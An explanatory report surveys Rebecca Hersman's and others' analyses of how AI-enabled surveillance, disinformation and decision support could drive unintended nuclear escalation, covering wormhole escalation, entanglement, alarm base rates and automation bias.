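# Rebecca Hersman on artificial intelligence and unintended nuclear escalation

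## Hersman's work and the idea of wormhole escalation

Rebecca Hersman is an American specialist in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons policy. In 2019 and 2020, writing alone and with colleagues, she argued that new information technology could push a crisis between nuclear-armed states towards nuclear war even if no government intended to start one. Analysts call this unintended escalation. Hersman calls its most abrupt form a wormhole, in which a conflict jumps suddenly from below the level of open warfare to a strategic crisis, skipping the steps in between. Her argument covers artificial intelligence (AI) along with social media, cyber operations, satellites and hypersonic missiles.

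From 2009 to 2015, Hersman was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for countering weapons of mass destruction, where her work included the elimination of Syria's chemical weapons and the response to the Fukushima nuclear accident. In April 2015 she joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where she directed the Project on Nuclear Issues and wrote the texts most relevant to this report. She then led the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency of more than 2,200 staff that counters weapons of mass destruction, until January 2025. GovAI's *Rebecca Hersman*, a staff profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists her as a senior research scholar there and as adjunct staff at the policy research institute RAND. She also holds fellowships at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), according to IST's *Rebecca Hersman*,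 and at the Royal United Services Institute in London, according to RUSI's *Rebecca Hersman*.

### The ladder and the paradox

Hersman's idea of wormhole escalation responds to older ideas about nuclear crises. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first. This stability usually depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A government that expects devastating retaliation has little to gain from striking first. Firebreaks, which are clear separations between conventional and nuclear systems, also help because they make it easier for a conventional war to stop before it becomes nuclear.

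In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a low-level crisis to all-out nuclear war. On a ladder, leaders can tell roughly where they stand, see the next threshold coming and decide whether to cross it. Kahn also used the ladder to define "escalation dominance", which a state has if it is stronger than its rival on every rung, so the rival always loses by climbing.

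The same year, Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. The United States and the Soviet Union competed on roughly these terms for decades. They mostly kept to certain habits, such as fighting through third parties and not attacking each other's central territory.

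Hersman thinks neither idea is a safe guide any longer. In her 2020 paper *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, she argues that Kahn's ladder assumes states respond proportionately and share one understanding of deterrence. Rivals today don't agree on where a disinformation campaign or a network intrusion belongs on the ladder. The nine states with nuclear weapons have very different arsenals and aims. Habits of restraint have also weakened, because influence campaigns work directly on a rival's population, and the online trolls who spread them may care little about the interests of the government that started them.

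She draws a new paradox from this. As states compete harder below the threshold of war, the risk of a strategic crisis may rise even while the risk of conventional war falls. Holes may open "in the fabric of deterrence", and states may fall through them unintentionally. She describes how this could happen through influence campaigns, the loss of firebreaks, or the behaviour of regional nuclear powers.

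### Deepfakes and the front door

AI matters most in Hersman's account of influence campaigns. Deepfakes, realistic audio or video forgeries made with machine learning, could produce what she calls a "fake-out", in which leaders act hastily before anyone exposes the forgery. Even a president who knows that a recording is fake may feel pressure to act too soon, or to hold back when action is necessary, if enough of the public believes it. An adversary could also release so many conflicting stories that officials cannot sort true from false in time, or could recruit part of the rival's population to obstruct its own government.

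Hersman also expects AI algorithms to pick out the people most open to a message, including military communities and those who live near sensitive facilities, and to tailor what each group sees. In arms control, she worries that negotiators and inspectors could become targets for blackmail or encrypted bribes.

Her most original point concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Hersman describes a "front-door" attack, which targets public confidence in NC3, as distinct from the "back-door" attack specialists have long feared, in which hackers disable or disrupt the systems themselves. The United States built its NC3 during the Cold War for security, speed and secrecy, and took public trust for granted, so citizens know very little about how a president would reach a nuclear decision. In a crisis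 lasting days or weeks they would start to ask, and an adversary could supply false answers, such as that the president is unfit or that the warning system has failed, without penetrating a protected network. Secrecy guards against spies and hackers, but it does little to stop rumours and may make them worse.

Hersman's real cases support the early steps of this account better than the later ones. After American armoured vehicles collided on a road in Lithuania during a NATO exercise, a fabricated image suggested that they had killed a local child. Hersman calls the image a deepfake but offers no evidence that machine learning produced it. Lithuania's defence minister publicly treated it as a deliberate attempt to discredit the allies. In 2018, after someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Britain with a chemical weapon, researchers at King's College London counted 138 contradictory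 narratives on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik within four weeks. The Western reaction was still fairly quick and united. Governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, though some European Union states declined to join in. Hersman may be right that a less alert British response could have let the disinformation succeed.

The India-Pakistan crisis of February 2019 is a more serious test, because both states have nuclear weapons. A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir. India then bombed what it described as terrorist bases at Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan sent its own aircraft across the line that divides Kashmir, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. False stories spread widely on WhatsApp and Facebook during the crisis. Many were about India's coming election, for which the ruling party had 1.2 million volunteers running its social media campaign.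 The two sides disagreed even on whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16.

Those volunteers were people, and AI played little part in the episode. The crisis also ended without a wider war. Hersman suggests that each government could stop without admitting defeat because it could tell its public a different story of victory. Disinformation may therefore have helped to calm this crisis, which fits poorly with her thesis. She regards the calm as temporary, since each round of competing falsehoods could raise the level at which the next begins, a process she calls "disinformation racing". Her worry is reasonable, but one crisis is not enough to confirm it.

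### Lost firebreaks and regional powers

In Hersman's account of firebreaks, AI adds to a danger that would exist without it, because nuclear-armed states increasingly use the same missiles, satellites and communications for conventional and nuclear missions. Specialists call this mixing entanglement. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry either kind of warhead. A state that blinds a satellite to win a conventional battle may therefore convince its enemy that a nuclear strike is coming. AI adds speed and reach to surveillance, which makes these shared systems more useful and so more tempting to attack.

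AI is almost absent from the discussion of regional nuclear powers, which focuses on political and geographical causes. States such as Israel and North Korea may be too small to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. In a crisis, they might feel that they could only use their weapons by striking first. Openness about nuclear forces, often agreed through arms control treaties, helped to stabilise relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some smaller states instead rely on keeping their arsenals secret, and Hersman thinks sudden exposure could destabilise a crisis involving them.

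Larger powers can be drawn in too. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan became openly nuclear-armed, Pakistani forces tried to seize ground in the Kargil district of Kashmir, and American diplomacy helped end the fighting. Hersman worries that governments may learn from such rescues to expect American help and take greater risks, which could pull the United States through a wormhole it did not open. Allies under American nuclear protection may behave similarly, and she borrows the political scientist Barry Posen's term "reckless drivers" for them. Hersman treats digital technology here mainly as an equaliser that lets weak states strike at strong ones, as in North Korea's 2014 cyber attack on Sony.

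### A mechanism or a pattern

To count as a mechanism, the wormhole would need a chain of steps leading from one level of conflict to another. The account of lost firebreaks gives such a chain, in which one side attacks a shared system for conventional reasons and the other misreads the attack and responds with nuclear weapons. The account of small arsenals also gives one, but the account of disinformation leaves the chain incomplete. Hersman shows in some detail how a disinformation campaign could leave a public mistrustful and a president distracted, but she says much less about why a distracted president would use nuclear weapons. Some of the effects she lists, such as slower decisions and delayed retaliation, might keep a crisis from growing.

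Hersman uses "strategic" both for attacks on a country's core interests and institutions and for the level of conflict at which nuclear weapons come into play, which obscures part of this gap. An influence campaign can be strategic in the first sense but far from strategic in the second.

The wormhole is better understood as a pattern that several mechanisms could produce. Hersman suggests as much in her acknowledgements, where she writes that wormholes "might better describe many escalation dynamics". The description is useful because it gives officials reason not to count on a series of recognisable thresholds at which they can pause, and because it brings specialists in disinformation together with specialists in nuclear forces. But it is hard to disprove, and none of the historical cases contains a completed jump. At Kargil and Balakot, the fighting escalated through steps that Kahn would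 have recognised before it stopped.

Syed Ali Zia Jaffery has applied the model to India and Pakistan in a commentary on a website of CSIS, the think tank where Hersman developed it. He finds it useful on the whole, and argues that either country could inflame sectarian tension through fake accounts more easily than it could launch an air strike. Such manipulation would also be harder to trace and deter. He adds that Pakistan might redraw its red lines to include social unrest, information blackouts or large cyber attacks on its institutions. That would supply the step missing from the account of disinformation, because Pakistan would itself be tying online manipulation to its military thresholds, perhaps its nuclear ones.

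Jaffery is less persuaded by Hersman's argument about firebreaks. He writes that India and Pakistan have been slow to acquire the disruptive technologies she describes, and that the barrier between conventional and nuclear war still holds in South Asia. It helped to restrain both sides from Kargil to Balakot, partly because the fear of crossing it brought in outside mediators. He also objects more generally that if leaders believe a crisis could run out of control without warning, that belief may itself deter them from starting one. This is a real difficulty for Hersman, but the risk can deter only leaders who see it, and much of her argument concerns governments that think they are acting safely below the threshold of war.

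### Hersman on AI from 2019 to 2026

The wormhole article was the broadest of several related texts. A year earlier, in *When Is More Actually Less?*, Hersman and Stadler (2019) had questioned the assumption that better strategic situational awareness always makes a crisis safer. Strategic situational awareness is the ability to see what an adversary is doing, detect attacks and tell real attacks from false alarms. They named AI, new sensors and high-bandwidth networks among the tools transforming it, and identified three dangers: provocation, entanglement and information complexity. They also saw an opposite danger, that cautious leaders would refuse to use the new tools and "fly blind". Hersman, Younis and colleagues developed the argument at length in the CSIS study *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, published in March 2020. The wormhole article draws on that study for its section on firebreaks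 and adds material on disinformation and regional powers.

Since leaving government in 2025, Hersman has returned to AI with a different focus. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, set out a research agenda for RAND based on five expert workshops. They expect AI to improve detection and decision-making in a crisis but also to enable more dangerous weapons, and they think it complicates accepted ideas about arms races and strategic stability. That last point overlaps with her 2020 work, but only at a very general level.

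Her most detailed recent proposal concerns deliberate misuse. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) responds to a dispute over Anthropic's model Mythos 5, which the company had held back from general release because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. On June 12 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model and its safeguarded version, Fable 5; access returned on June 30. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which officials and executives made up the rules as they went. She expects the next alarm to come from biology, where companies and government have no established way to share what they know.

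As a remedy, Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, a standing body in which cleared staff from government and the AI companies would exchange classified intelligence and test models against it. Companies would report suspicious behaviour and dangerous capabilities without sharing identifiable user logs. In return, they would get some liability protection, and a firewall would keep regulators and police from using the information to punish them. Hersman suggests basing the center's legal oversight on that of the National Counterterrorism Center.

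In this proposal, Hersman treats nuclear weapons as something a hostile state or group might build with AI's help. She does not discuss crises between nuclear powers, false warnings or wormholes. She neither repeats nor revises her 2020 argument, but addresses a different problem, deliberate harm.

Hersman continues to address the older subject in her work for IST on AI in nuclear command. She spoke at a dinner before the institute's April 2025 workshop, according to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025). She now sits on the project's executive committee and chairs its working group on global perspectives. In *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026), IST warned that uneven adoption of AI among nuclear-armed states could upset stability by shortening decision time, encouraging automation bias (the tendency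 to accept a machine's output without enough checking) or threatening second-strike forces. These concerns are close to those of Hersman's CSIS years, but IST published them in its own name. Its final recommendations are due by late 2026.

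## AI in surveillance and the line between conventional and nuclear forces

During the Cold War, governments had good reason to think that watching a nuclear rival closely made war less likely. Early warning gave leaders more time to decide and helped them recognise false alarms. It also gave the rival little cause for worry, because the American radars that watched for Soviet missiles stood well outside Soviet territory, in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, and were little help in a first strike. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues argue that newer surveillance is less reassuring, because much of it works from inside a rival's airspace or computer networks, and it can help aim weapons as well as detect them. A state that uses it to understand a crisis may therefore make the crisis worse.

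Hersman wrote the study with Reja Younis, Bryce Farabaugh, Bethany Goldblum and Andrew Reddie. They relied on unclassified sources, so some of the technology may be more advanced than they describe. They examined 28 technologies, from small satellites to sensors built into living plants. One of the 28 is AI analysis software, but AI also contributes to several others.

### How the study rates AI

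To compare such different technologies, Hersman and colleagues used eight risk factors.

| Risk factor | What it means |
|---|---|
| Predictive | Lets a state anticipate a rival's actions |
| Preemptive | Lets a state disrupt those actions before the rival completes them |
| Action-enabling | Opens new military options |
| Intrusive | Has to enter a rival's territory, airspace or networks |
| Destructive | Can disable or degrade a rival's systems |
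| Clandestine | Gains much of its value from secrecy and does harm if discovered |
| Vulnerable | A rival can stop it from working |
| Dual-use | Serves both conventional and nuclear missions |

Hersman and colleagues rate AI analysis software as mainly predictive and vulnerable. A year earlier, Frierson and Arias (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Analysis Applications*, a primer for the same project, had labelled it vulnerable, clandestine and dual-use. The lists differ partly because the study names only the dominant risks of each technology, while the primer's text adds several that its label omits. But the two papers also disagree about whether the software could be preemptive. Frierson and Arias think it could, because it might let leaders act against a rival's nuclear forces in time. Hersman and colleagues reply, in effect, that a prediction is preemptive only if it comes with a reason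 and a means to interrupt what it predicts. They are right to be careful, since software cannot stop a missile without sensors to supply data and weapons to fire. Leaving out "dual-use" is harder to justify, because one program may be able to find both conventional and nuclear missiles.

Frierson and Arias describe four uses of AI in analysis. Data mining gathers signs of military activity from news, social media and internet-connected devices, which hold far more material than people could collect by hand. Data fusion combines different kinds of intelligence, such as images and intercepted signals, to reveal things that no single source would show. In first-pass analysis, software sorts through video and images and flags items for a human to examine, as the Pentagon's Project Maven did with footage from small drones. Predictive software looks for new patterns that might warn of an attack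 or help analysts follow a mobile missile, whereas people train first-pass software to recognise patterns they already know.

The output of each use can feed into the others, so mistakes can spread between them. Frierson and Arias report that an algorithm being tested grossly overestimated the number of North Korean weapon batteries meant to keep enemy forces at a distance, because the country's burial sites look similar from above. Researchers have also tricked sophisticated image software into misclassifying objects that a person would easily recognise. General-purpose models now handle many tasks, so the primer's broader criticism that an AI program can do only the narrow task it was trained for is badly outdated, but deliberate deception remains a problem.

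Hersman and colleagues discuss automation mainly in drones, underwater vehicles and other platforms that collect information with little or no human input, not in machines that launch nuclear weapons. Because these platforms carry no crew, a government may send them where it would not risk a pilot, and its rival may feel freer to shoot them down. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft, and President Trump reportedly authorised strikes in response before calling them off. Hersman and Stadler point out that a war with Iran would at least have stayed non-nuclear.

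### Provocation and entanglement

Of the study's three dangers, information complexity concerns how leaders handle what they learn, while provocation and entanglement arise from the collecting itself.

The argument that surveillance can provoke a state assumes, first, that the most useful surveillance often has to cross a border or enter a network. Second, the state being watched must be unable to tell what the intruder is for. Hersman and colleagues make this plausible by pointing out that armed and unarmed drones look much alike and that hackers use similar techniques to read a network and to damage it. Third, the state must suspect the worst, as governments often do when a rival calls its own actions defensive. Finally, it must decide that responding with force is safer than waiting.

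The state conducting surveillance can also provoke a rival without any misunderstanding. It may collect information for defence, discover where the rival keeps its nuclear weapons, and see a chance to destroy them. If the rival suspects this, it has a reason to fire first. According to the study, this danger is greatest when one arsenal is much smaller than the other. If North Korea believed that the United States could track and destroy its mobile missiles, it might treat any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace as the start of an attack. That belief would have some basis, since Reuters reported in 2018 on a secret American pilot programme that used AI to help track North Korean launchers.

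Entanglement can occur without anyone crossing a border. When an enemy attacks or spies on equipment used for both conventional and nuclear missions, the owner cannot tell which mission is the target, even if the enemy's reasons are conventional. Nuclear escalation follows only if the owner fears for its nuclear forces and thinks it must act before losing them.

Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites only looked for nuclear missile launches, but their successors also guide missile defences and support conventional forces. Some Chinese experts have argued that China should consider attacking these satellites in a conventional war so that its regional missiles could get past American defences. Washington might conclude that China was disabling the satellites before a nuclear attack on American cities. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar whose work the study draws on, calls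 this "misinterpreted warning". Newer hypersonic and cruise missiles add to the problem because they can evade the older warning network, so the United States may have to use conventional sensors to detect nuclear attacks as well.

### Searching for Chinese missiles

AI has a clearer role in a short example from Frierson and Arias. In it, the United States uses anomaly detection, software that picks out departures from a normal pattern, to find China's conventional mobile missiles. China feels less secure because the same software could plausibly find its nuclear missiles. The primer's example ends there, but the study's account of provocation suggests how a crisis might develop.

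American commanders know they are looking for conventional launchers, which threaten their forces in the region, but they may not know which of the launchers they find carry nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders may know a search is under way, but they do not know its purpose or how well the software works, because the United States has to keep the details secret to stop China from defeating the software. They fear losing the weapons they need for retaliation if they wait for proof. They could move nuclear launchers out of their bases or attack American sensors. The software is built to detect anomalies such as this movement. Washington might then mistake an effort to protect the missiles for preparation to fire them, and consider striking before they disappear.

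The most important premise is that China's leaders believe the United States could find and destroy enough of their nuclear forces to prevent retaliation. If they expected plenty of missiles to survive, they would have little reason to use nuclear weapons early, even if they misread the purpose of the search.

It is also uncertain whether fear would lead to nuclear use. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), note that China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically stores warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. A collective body may also have to approve a nuclear decision. These arrangements allow more time to discover a mistake, although China could bring warheads and launchers together during a long crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China is probably building up its nuclear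 forces partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons. This suggests that surveillance could lead to a larger arsenal long before any launch, which is a slower danger than the one in the example.

### What AI can find and what rivals fear

Even if an attacker knows exactly where a mobile missile launcher is, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn (2018) illustrate this in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* with a model developed at RAND. If a missile from a submarine takes ten minutes to arrive, the attacker needs three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to cover one launcher. With nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by, the attacker needs only one or two. Conventional weapons become practical if they can arrive within a few minutes.

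By this estimate, attacking 50 launchers with the larger submarine warheads would take 150 warheads, an enormous nuclear strike, even if the software had located every target. A conventional attack would require weapons very near the launchers, and their arrival might itself cause panic. Better guidance in the last moments of flight could reduce the number of warheads needed, but Geist and Lohn expected some of the obstacles to remain in 2040.

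They still thought AI could destabilise a crisis, because a rival might believe the tracking worked. They suggested that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than an effective one. Secrecy makes the problem worse, as Frierson and Arias also observe, because both sides may overestimate software that neither has seen perform in a war.

Russia's behaviour partly supports this argument. Geist and Lohn connect Russian fears about American targeting and missile defence with Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to find its own way to the American coast. They also point to Russia's return to large missiles in fixed silos, which it might have to launch while an attack was still under way. These are costly responses to a threat that may never fully exist. But Russia was worried about missile defence and precise weapons as well as AI, so it is hard to tell from its choices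 how much AI alone would frighten a government.

In a more recent SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer expect key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to survive in the near term, because submarines, silo fields and multiple airbases remain difficult to destroy together, even with AI. Smaller and less varied arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The paper reviews existing work and includes no new test of tracking technology, but if their judgement is correct, Hersman's argument about provocation applies more strongly to North Korea than to China.

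Hersman and colleagues warn that light-based imaging and magnetic sensors might one day expose submarines that carry nuclear missiles, but they do not show that anyone can follow one reliably. Their evidence is stronger on land, where radar satellites can now detect moving vehicles and measure their speed and direction.

The war in Ukraine is a partial test of whether conventional attacks on nuclear forces lead to nuclear escalation. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and against early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not used nuclear weapons, which counts against any simple claim that such attacks cause escalation. But it kept most of its means of retaliation, and it had no reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow,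 because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. The same attacks by the United States would have been far more alarming.

Edward Geist later developed another reason to doubt that AI will expose nuclear forces, which is that the side hiding them can also use AI. Participants in the RAND workshops behind the 2018 paper had already disagreed about whether AI could expose these forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought AI could make it possible to track and target retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, replied that machine learning is so easy to fool that states could keep their launchers hidden.

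In the 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe. Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book explains Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy's sensors. Geist thinks complete awareness of the battlefield is unattainable, because collecting more data does not remove the difficulty of reasoning under uncertainty. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents this as a way for nuclear deterrence to survive advances in AI.

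Deception would weaken the central premise of the Chinese example, but only if Chinese leaders trusted their deception to work. They could not easily check, because the United States would be unlikely to reveal which decoys it had recognised. Deception could also help an attacker, and Geist and Lohn warn that a state might strike first if it believed it could fool its rival's warning system.

Horowitz (2026) suggests that the more a nuclear-armed state trusts its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. This is a tentative judgement, made while military AI is still young. If he is right, better surveillance could do harm even without an attack, because a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate may rely on faster and riskier systems.

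### Separation or restraint

In the final chapter of *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman and colleagues reject "disentanglement", which would rebuild the firebreaks by giving conventional and nuclear missions separate equipment, as a primary means of reducing risk. Shared systems are cheaper and more flexible, and Hersman and her colleagues cannot imagine the United States fighting a conventional war without them. AI tools and sensors can also move from one platform to another, so the separation might not last.

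Hersman and colleagues would rather manage the shared systems. They want conventional and nuclear planners to prepare for crises together, and officials to discuss surveillance with allies and possible enemies beforehand. They also want autonomous platforms to be able to obey political limits on where they go. Hersman and Stadler also suggest more open surveillance methods, so that a rival is less likely to discover secret surveillance and assume an attack. These methods might reveal less, but they could help reassure the other side.

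Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* comes closer to recommending restraint than complete separation. He proposed that governments first give these risks more weight when planning wars and buying equipment, and later try to agree limits on threatening behaviour. Parthemore and Dill argued more directly for separation in *Paint the B-52s Brightly* (2024). They considered it essential to reduce confusion between conventional and nuclear weapons.

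The Cold War offers some support for separation. An attack on a satellite that only watched for nuclear missiles could hardly look like conventional war, so each side had good reason to leave the other's satellites alone. But the separation was never complete. Hersman and colleagues acknowledge that the United States has never had communications satellites reserved for nuclear operations, which fits poorly with the "bright line" they describe in that period. A partial separation, limited to early warning, has worked before and might still be worth the drawbacks.

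Even if the United States used only conventional satellites to search for Chinese missiles, China could still fear what their images revealed about its nuclear launchers. China could make its conventional and nuclear missiles easier to tell apart, but this might also make the nuclear ones easier to target.

Limits on where states place their weapons fit this case better. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. Inspectors could more easily check the position of a missile battery than the purpose of an algorithm. Even if the software found a launcher, weapons farther away would take longer to reach it. But the United States might want the same weapons nearby to defend its allies in a conventional war, and would have to decide whether reassuring China was worth weakening that defence.

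## AI in decision support, decision time and misperception

Governments increasingly use software to help leaders understand the information that surveillance collects. Decision-support software sorts, interprets or predicts, but a human still makes the decision. Hersman and her co-authors worry that in a nuclear crisis leaders may have too little time to use such software well, or may misjudge its output.

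### Warning and the time to decide

Hersman and colleagues conclude that leaders will have to deal with enormous amounts of information "on compressed timeframes", with few firebreaks left to slow a crisis. Frierson and Arias, by contrast, expect faster and more precise AI analysis to give leaders more time to decide, as early warning did during the Cold War.

Both claims can be true, because a leader's time to decide runs from the first warning to the last moment when acting would still help, and AI can shift either point. Suppose a program detects that a rival is fuelling missiles, hours before an early-warning satellite could detect a launch. Officials could spend those hours checking, for example by pointing other satellites at the launch pads, as Hersman and colleagues suggest. But the warning may also reveal a chance to destroy the missiles on the ground. That chance ends once the missiles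 are ready to fire, so a leader who wants to keep the option has a deadline that would not have existed without the program.

The rival may also face a deadline if it fears losing its weapons before it can use them. Early warning therefore gives more time mainly to leaders who can safely let an opportunity pass, usually those with a secure second-strike capability.

### Information complexity

Leaders can also run out of time because they have too much to read. Hersman and her co-authors use the term information complexity for leaders' difficulty in finding, managing and interpreting large amounts of unfamiliar information. The US Air Force describes the problem in terms of volume, velocity, variety and veracity: more data arrives, faster and in more formats, and much of it is irrelevant or wrong. AI can sort this material, but it also adds its own findings, which may conflict with other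 sources.

One possible result is decision paralysis, in which leaders fail to decide in time. Hersman and colleagues argue that this failure is itself a decision, because it gives the adversary an advantage and could lead to further escalation. Their evidence comes mostly from outside nuclear policy. Consumers, for example, take longer to choose when they have more information. In an experiment with simulated command tasks, Marusich and colleagues found that extra relevant information did not improve performance, and participants felt they understood the situation less well.

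This research makes overload plausible, but it doesn't show that delay leads to escalation. A president who is still deciding whether a warning is real has not ordered a launch. Delay is more dangerous when others don't wait for the president's decision, for instance if a local commander acts alone or the rival takes silence as a refusal to negotiate.

The other possible result is biased decision-making. People under stress simplify. They may give too much weight to the first report, to evidence that fits what they already believe, or to a past crisis they remember vividly. They may also connect unrelated events. Hersman and her co-authors take an example from the strategist Paul Bracken. In 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, Soviet naval exercises, the crash of a British jet in Syria and mistaken radar reports of Soviet troop movements together gave the impression that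 Moscow was about to intervene in Egypt. Software that combines many sources could help analysts recognize such a coincidence, or could present the false pattern to leaders sooner and more convincingly.

### Skeptics and true believers

Hersman and her co-authors think officials tend to fall into two camps over new technology. The "skeptics" discard findings they cannot explain, or never ask for them. AI is useful partly because it finds patterns people miss, but an official who does not recognise those patterns as signs of danger may dismiss them. Skeptics also have a political reason for caution, since leaders must defend their decisions in public and cannot easily do so if the evidence is secret or nobody understands how the software produced it. Some also fear manipulation, including deepfakes and corrupted training data.

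The "true believers" trust findings they cannot check. Research in business psychology suggests that people associate technology, especially unfamiliar technology, with success. In a crisis, the believers may have no independent way to verify the output of a complicated network of sensors and algorithms, so their confidence rests on the system's reputation.

The algorithm that mistook North Korean burial sites for military batteries illustrates both errors. A true believer would have accepted the inflated count and might have planned a much larger attack because of batteries that did not exist. A skeptic who heard about the mistake might reject the program's next finding, even if it was correct. An analyst who knew what Korean graves look like from above could have caught the error, but only by seeing the images as well as the total. The program was still in testing, so the case shows how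 such a mistake can arise, not that one has misled a government.

As a remedy, Hersman and her co-authors recommend training before a crisis. They cite experiments by Morewedge and colleagues in which computer games with personal feedback reduced six common biases by more than 30% immediately and by more than 20% up to three months later. It is unknown whether such training would help a president facing a nuclear warning. Officials also cannot learn from bias training how much to trust a particular program, and doubts about a poor one may be justified.

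### How much an alarm proves

How much an alarm should be trusted depends on how rare attacks are, as well as on how good the software is. In the author's illustration, which doesn't describe a real system, a warning tool catches 99% of real attack preparations and gives a false alarm in 1% of the periods when no attack is coming. One alert period in 1,000 is real.

Over 100,000 alert periods, 100 would be real, and the tool would catch 99 of them. It would also give 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 periods. The share of correct alarms would be:

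99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

The tool's alarm would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, but a true believer who heard that the tool was 99% accurate could easily assume that the alarm was 99% certain. A skeptic would also be wrong to ignore the alarm, because it would raise the chance of a real attack from 0.1% to 9%, which is ample reason to check other sources. If a second, equally accurate tool also gave an alarm, and its errors were independent of the first tool's, the chance would rise to about 91%. Two tools that used the same satellite or learned from the same simulated attacks would not have independent errors.

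The tool would be much better at reassurance, missing only one real preparation in almost 99,000 periods when it raised no alarm. This fits the argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) that decision support could calm a crisis by showing leaders that no attack is coming.

Nobody knows what rate of real attacks to use in this calculation, and the rate would change during a crisis. If one period in ten contained a real attack, an alarm would be right about 92% of the time. Leaders who already expect an attack will therefore find the same alarm far more convincing, even if their expectation is wrong.

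Nor could anyone measure the 99% figure, because, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, there is no real data on preparations for a surprise nuclear attack against which to test a warning tool. AI has improved greatly since they wrote, and a modern model might reason about unfamiliar evidence much as a human analyst does, but developers still lack that data. Preparing to attack may also look the same as preparing to retaliate, in which case the tool could detect the activity correctly and still mislead its users about the purpose.

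Governments also differ over which error they fear more. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, because they doubt their warning systems and fear a sudden strike on their nuclear forces. A government that fears missing an attack might make its tool more sensitive. If the tool in the illustration caught 99.9% of real preparations but gave false alarms 5% of the time, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

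### Horowitz on automation and speed

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, shares much of Hersman's concern about misplaced trust. With Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, he gives a Soviet example. The KGB built a computer program, VRYAN, to compare Soviet and American strength so that leaders would know when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's calculations reflected those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made the numbers more persuasive to them. In 1983 Moscow reportedly put forces on higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise it suspected was cover for an attack.

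The same year, the officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. His screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even and correctly reported a malfunction. The satellite had detected flashes of light, and Horowitz and colleagues argue that a display that read "flash" would have made it clearer that a missile launch was only one interpretation. Such a display would help operators who trust the system to question it and give those who distrust it something to check, although it would take longer to use.

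Horowitz and colleagues focus more than Hersman on what machines do without a human decision. Information complexity can cause escalation only if it affects what leaders or commanders do. But an unmanned aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could cause a crisis by malfunctioning or being hacked, even if every leader understood the situation. Horowitz and colleagues cite an American stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011 as an example of a government losing control of an unmanned aircraft.

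Speed in conventional war is also a concern. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* introduces a talk on how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and the stability of deterrence. Horowitz argues in the 2019 paper that such weapons react faster than people, so a state that uses them may win battles before its enemy can respond. A nuclear-armed enemy that fears losing this quickly might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, or strike first. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), he adds that speed makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgements, which makes them more likely to leave the thinking to an algorithm.

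Hersman and her co-authors argue that time runs short mainly because information reveals an opportunity or a threat. Horowitz adds a cause they develop less fully, that the fighting itself may move too fast for leaders to follow. But he also sees reasons for doubt, because nuclear-armed states already plan for sudden conventional defeat and their leaders have a strong interest in keeping control over escalation. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner could also restore some of the time lost to faster missiles.

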